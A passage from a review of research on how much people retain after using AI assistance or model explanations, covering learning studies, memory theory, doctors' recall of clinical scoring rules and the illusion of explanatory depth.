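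With 8 to 12 people in each group on the second day, only a large difference would have shown up. Five of the 13 people who explained their predictions didn't return, compared with two of the 14 who only predicted, so some of the apparent improvement may come from who stayed. The experiment gives no sign that people forgot the robots' behaviour overnight. But every group was trained, so the results can't show how well people would have predicted without the lesson, and participants weren't asked what they thought mud cost.

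### Later tests of AI help in general

More studies have tested what people retain after using AI to study or work. Their evidence is indirect because the AI wasn't explaining a model and the tests covered school subjects or professional skills. They are still useful here because they tested people after longer delays and most had a comparison group.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these studies. In one, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 to some of nearly 1,000 high-school students while they practised mathematics. Compared with the control group, students with unrestricted access got grades 48 per cent higher in practice but 17 per cent lower in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. This resembles the nutrition results, where people learned when the AI left the last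 step to them.

Wiles and colleagues (2026) studied management consultants doing data-science tasks. According to Trattner's summary in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 did the tasks better, but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. A Fortune article about the study (2024) compares the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

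Other results are more favourable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept part of that advantage a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, so those who used it as a tutor may have been more interested in the topic. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), students with ChatGPT or Google did better at first than students with an electronic textbook, but three weeks later the three groups were level on the simpler tasks.

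| Study | When the test took place | Comparison group | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | later exam, delay not given | practised without AI | 17% lower grades |
| Wiles and colleagues | afterwards, delay not given | ordinary online resources | no better |
| Contractor and Reyes | one week later | studied without AI | part of the gain remained |
| *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* | three weeks later | electronic textbook | about equal on simpler tasks |
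| Rani and colleagues | two weeks after the previous session | none | no significant change |

The last row comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed the same items with an AI, and then judged new ones alone. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. This is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't measure retention. People judged the new items right after a long conversation with the AI, so fatigue may have contributed to the drop.

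The items participants judged at the start of each session are a better test of what lasted, because two weeks had passed since they last used the AI. Accuracy on these items was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the difference was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). The study had no group that never used the AI, so even a clear fall could have come from harder items or waning interest.

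A study can also last for months without testing what people remember months after they last had help. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which 133 patent lawyers took part for three months and then did a task without AI. Among senior lawyers, those who had used AI did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. The task measured what the lawyers could do after months of using AI, but not how much they would remember after months without it.

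People may do poorly on a later test because they never learned the material, not because they forgot it. Bastani's students, for example, may have copied solutions without ever understanding them. To distinguish forgetting from never learning, a study needs to test people without AI both immediately and later, as Contractor and Reyes did. A study of how well people recall a model's factors would need the same two tests.

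Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for a similar loss in the records of a widely used mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem on supervised tests fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60 per cent right, this would bring them down to about 53 per cent. The estimate is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2 to 44 per cent), and the records don't show which students used AI.

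### Practice, retrieval and spacing

Trattner summarises research on human memory that suggests some reasons why people might retain so little from AI help. People learn more by working out an answer than by receiving it. They can also learn from failed attempts if they then get the answer or an explanation. They remember knowledge longer if they use it at spaced intervals than if they use it the same number of times in quick succession. How well people do during practice is a poor guide to what they will remember, because easy practice can teach less than hard practice.

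People tend to remember something better after recalling it from memory than after reading it again, which is called the retrieval practice effect. They have no reason to recall an explanation that is always on the screen. The house-price study hid the factors on the first page, which gave participants 30 chances to try to recall them before seeing them again. Participants may therefore have remembered the factors better than someone who used the same explanation at work, where it would normally stay in view.

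Testing people also makes forgetting harder to measure, because a test gives them practice at recalling the material. Narayan's participants had already recalled the robots' behaviour on the first day, which may have helped them on the second. A study could measure forgetting without this help by giving some participants only the later test.

Nearly all the experiments on explanations fit the practice into one session, which is the opposite of spacing. In the activation equation described earlier, the trace left by each use fades at the same rate, so after a long delay spacing makes little difference. The version that Trattner uses, which comes from Pavlik and Anderson (2005), adds a rule for the rate of fading:

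decay rate = δ × e^(activation just before the use) + α

Here δ and α are constants, and a trace of age t has a strength of t^(−decay rate). If the knowledge is still fresh when somebody uses it again, its activation is high and the new trace fades faster than it would if the knowledge had weakened first. For example, the decay rate might be 0.6 for a trace formed a minute after the previous use and 0.4 for one formed a week after. Each time a trace becomes ten times older, the first trace loses 75 per cent of its strength and the second loses 60 per cent.

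On this account, people who see thirty houses in one afternoon should remember the weights less well in the long term than people who see ten houses a week for three weeks. An estate agent who sees a few houses each day gets spaced practice, so a single-session experiment could underestimate what the agent would remember. The always-visible explanation would work in the other direction. No experiment has measured either effect on memory of the factors.

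### Verification Learning Theory

Trattner's theory is meant to predict when people who use an accurate AI will still learn to judge for themselves. It applies only when people decide whether evidence supports a claim, with an AI's verdict available, and then read a correct explanation from another source. For example, the claim might be that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise, when the only trial was on trained athletes. The rule to learn is that a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study.

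The central idea is the check, which means trying to apply the rule to the evidence before reading the explanation. The theory makes three main assumptions about it:

- People check less the more reliable they think the AI is, unless the task can't be done without checking.
- Every genuine check strengthens memory of the rule by the same amount, whatever prompted it and whether or not it succeeds.
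- Reading the explanation without having checked teaches much less.

People's view of the AI's reliability starts with what they hear about it and changes with experience:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts that proved right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

κ is the number of verdicts a person counts the statement as. Suppose someone hears that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and gives this the weight of 10 verdicts (κ = 10). After they see 20 correct verdicts, their estimate rises to (8 + 20) / 30 ≈ 93 per cent, and they will check less often than at the start.

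The theory's most surprising prediction is that people who hear that an AI sometimes errs will judge new claims better months later than people who hear that it is always right, even if both groups see the same correct verdicts. The theory also predicts that this advantage will disappear when the task forces everyone to check. One such task is to identify which change to the trial would alter the right conclusion. People can't do this by copying the AI's verdict. Extra effort that involves no checking should make no difference.

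In a rival account, doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read the explanation more carefully. If so, the warning would still help a little when everyone has to check. Trattner estimates that ruling out an effect larger than two percentage points would take about 530 people in each condition.

The paper's numbers come from simulations of the theory, not from people. In a simulated test 90 days after practice, requiring a check raised accuracy by a median of 5.8 points, and the warning raised it by 2.4. Most of the pattern follows from the assumptions. For example, the program gives every check the same value, so the warning has no effect at all when everyone checks. The simulations show what the theory implies and how large an experiment would need to be, but they are not evidence that people learn this way.

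The nutrition experiments fit the theory's general idea, since people learned when they had to use the explanation to reach an answer. They don't test the theory, because the explanation came from the AI itself and participants were tested only immediately. The theory also doesn't cover memory for weights. The same idea could still apply to a house-price explanation, where hiding the surrogate's total would make participants use the factors instead of copying the total. If using the factors is what makes people remember them, this should improve recall a month later, though participants would have to do more arithmetic.

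## Surveys of professionals' memory for scoring rules and of users' own sense of understanding

Experiments on explanations rarely follow people for more than a day, but doctors use some simple published scoring rules for years. Like a global explanation, a scoring rule specifies which attributes matter and how to combine them, and a doctor may have to apply it from memory. Research on these rules is indirect evidence, since nobody wrote them to explain an AI model, but it gives some idea of what people can retain through months of ordinary work.

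### Rules that doctors learn by heart

The Ottawa ankle rules help doctors decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray if the bone is tender at certain points or if the patient can't take four steps. A similar list covers the foot. A single positive finding is enough, so doctors have no weights to add up.

Kharel, Zadro and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of the ankle rules and four others in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (2023). In a 2005 survey by Brehaut and colleagues, 89 per cent of emergency physicians called the ankle rules easy to remember. In the group's survey a year later, 60 per cent said the same of a rule about neck injuries. Across four surveys, a median of 69 per cent of emergency physicians said they used the ankle rules regularly.

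Tests of knowledge give less favourable results. In one study, clinicians were given four scenarios covered by a rule on head scans, and senior physicians answered 59 per cent correctly and nurses 44 per cent. Another test, on the Ottawa knee rules, had three scenarios and two questions about the guideline. Only 2 per cent of physicians got everything right, but another 79 per cent made just one mistake. If most of them missed the same question, a single gap in knowledge or a badly worded question could explain why so few got full marks.

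These tests can't separate forgetting from never having learned. In a Turkish survey about the head-scan rule, 36 per cent of doctors said they had no knowledge of it at all. A randomised trial, St. Justine's Hospital's *Mnemonic for the Ottawa Ankle Rule*, comes closer to measuring forgetting. It enrolled 191 medical students and residents. Some received a standard description of the ankle and foot rules, and others also received a mnemonic, "44-55-66-PM". *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, a review of ways to get clinicians to use such rules, gives their average knowledge scores:

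| | After three weeks | After five to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle, description only | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Ankle, with mnemonic | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Foot, description only | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Foot, with mnemonic | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The ankle scores are out of 13. The review prints the last two foot scores in the opposite order, but it describes the result as an improvement, so the higher score presumably belongs to the mnemonic group. It also reports "no effect" on the later ankle scores, although its p-value (.039) and confidence interval (0.57 to 1.81 points) indicate a difference.

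The mnemonic made no significant difference at three weeks but a clear difference months later. Nearly all the experiments on explanations tested people in a single session, so they could miss a benefit like this. Even the group without the mnemonic lost only about an eighth of its score between the two tests. Some of these people may have used the rules on patients in the meantime, though, and the first test gave them practice at recalling the rules. The averages also don't show which parts of the rules people forgot.

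### How far the comparison goes

A doctor has several advantages over the user of a pricing model. Doctors may learn a rule in medical school, hear it from colleagues and apply it to many patients. The rule also makes sense to them, since a broken bone is likely to be tender, whereas nothing about houses would lead anyone to expect an intercept of −$697,000. People who write clinical rules can choose findings that are easy to remember, while an algorithm that fits a surrogate picks the numbers that best imitate the model. Remembering a clinical rule perfectly is also enough to apply it, which isn't true of a surrogate. If clinicians get many scenarios wrong despite these advantages, people who study an explanation for an afternoon will probably remember less of it.

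Clinical scores that add up points are a closer match to weights. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), for example, gives 3 points for some findings, 1.5 for others and 1 for the rest. *GPs' familiarity with and use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, a 2019 survey of 401 British family doctors, found that more of them were familiar with this score and several others than in 2014. But a doctor who is familiar with a score can still look up the points every time.

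Doctors' reports of which rules they use are also weak evidence about their decisions. In an international survey, 7 per cent of emergency physicians said they regularly used one rule on neck injuries, while studies of patients' notes found a median use of 77 per cent. The surveys and the notes came from different places, and the notes counted as evidence of use if they mentioned the clinical features in the rule, which a doctor could record without thinking of the rule. A doctor who truthfully reports using a rule may also be reading it from a wall chart rather than remembering it. In one study that asked what would help clinicians use the neck rules, 89 per cent of respondents chose a laminated flowchart in the office.

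### The illusion of explanatory depth

A physician who calls a rule easy to remember is judging their own memory, and people often judge their own knowledge badly. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described one such error, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth: people think they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding and used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. Then they wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell along the way by about half a standard deviation. Ratings fell more for mechanisms than for film plots,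 facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes of the illusion, two of which are relevant to explanations of AI models. One is that people overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed. A reader with a table of weights on the screen may feel that they know the weights when they only know where to look. The other is that people can easily tell whether they know a country's capital, but have no clear idea of what it would mean to understand a mechanism completely. Knowing a weight is more like knowing a capital, so the illusion should be weaker if researchers ask "Do you know the weight for grade?" than if they ask "Do you understand how this model sets prices?"

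Gaviria and Corredor also had 262 students remember patterns of dots and syllables while rating their understanding of historical events. Students who did worse on the memory tasks tended to show a larger illusion of understanding. This link appeared only in an exploratory analysis, and making the tasks harder had no direct effect on the illusion.

### The illusion tested on a loan model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to local SHAP explanations of a random forest that predicted whether borrowers would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded red if that attribute raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. They could also bring up new requests or invent their own.

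On the rating scale, 1 meant knowing which attributes the model used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how the attributes interact. The table shows the average ratings from 107 online participants and from 40 people who did the study in a video call with a moderator.

| Time of the rating | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
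| After seeing only predictions | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Writing an account of the model significantly lowered the ratings only when a moderator was present. Participants with a moderator spent longer than those online, both on the explanations (9.8 minutes versus 3.8) and on the writing (10.9 minutes versus 6.7).

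Both groups rated their understanding of the model about as high after predicting its outputs as before. The online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the other group 2.85, where guessing would give 1.86. The online participants' ratings dropped only after they saw their results, by a full point. People apparently can't tell from making a prediction whether it is right, so a rating collected after a test but before the results is no more reliable than one collected before the test.

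Chromik and colleagues conclude that people overestimate what they learn from such explanations. The online ratings suggest that much of the overestimate existed before the explanations. People rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation, and the explanations added only 0.42. At the end, their ratings were lower than at the start, although they had presumably learned something. The study had no group that took the test after seeing only predictions, so it can't show whether explanations make people more overconfident than they would be without them.

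### What a change in a rating means

Failing to explain one thing, such as a can opener, seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general, so a fall in ratings doesn't always mean that they have discovered a particular gap in their knowledge. In three experiments, Meyers et al. (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Wilson had people explain six devices in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* and found that their ratings fell even more for six others they had not explained.

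Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. This can't easily explain the results for the loan model, where the online group's average fell by a point. Regression would bring high ratings down and low ratings up, leaving the average roughly unchanged.

According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may hear "How does this work?" as a question about how to operate something, and they rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. Similarly, somebody who rates their understanding of a pricing model highly may mean that they know how to read its screen.

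People's standards can also change between two ratings. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations of an AI system, but said in conversation that they had learned something. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they expected more of a "good understanding". Comparing ratings can therefore miss learning, as well as suggest learning where there was none.

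### Feeling able to predict a model

More recently, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked about prediction directly. They developed six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", and tested them on 200 people. The system labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It made some odd mistakes, for example labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the labels of new sentences, and then rated how predictable they found the system.

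The correlation between these ratings and the share of correct predictions was 0.05, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With 200 people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.19, but even then the ratings would account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy.

After accounting for trust and answers to other questions, Schuff and colleagues did find that people who considered the system more predictable also predicted it somewhat better (p = .01). People who trusted the system more predicted it worse. Since those who trusted it also tended to find it predictable, the two tendencies may cancel out in the simple correlation. This finding is of limited help to a researcher who has only the ratings and wants to know who learned what.

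Different factors also affected the ratings and the predictions. Some participants saw the importance of each word as highlighting, and others saw the same numbers as a bar chart. Highlighting made the system feel more predictable (p = .01), but the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Schuff and colleagues also added random noise to the word scores for two further groups, who saw no explanations. The noise made these participants' predictions much less accurate, but they felt just as able to predict. The study has no ratings from before the test, so it doesn't replicate the loan experiment, but it also suggests that people who have not seen their results don't know how well they are doing.

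People can also underestimate how much they have learned. Schuff and colleagues describe a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because they took the extra effort as a sign of failure. Similarly, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations showing a model's inner workings improved people's measured understanding but not their own sense of it. Even if retrieval practice helps users remember the factors, they may well prefer a screen that doesn't require it.

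Bo and colleagues tested recall of factors in experiments on house prices, and Wang and colleagues did so with related models. In these experiments, types of explanation that led to different performance mostly received similar ratings of helpfulness. Researchers still rely on such ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that people felt they understood an AI model's decisions better when the charts came with text written by a language model, and that this feeling partly accounted for their greater trust in the AI. Such a result may help predict whether people will accept a system, but it is almost no evidence that they could say the next day what the charts had shown.
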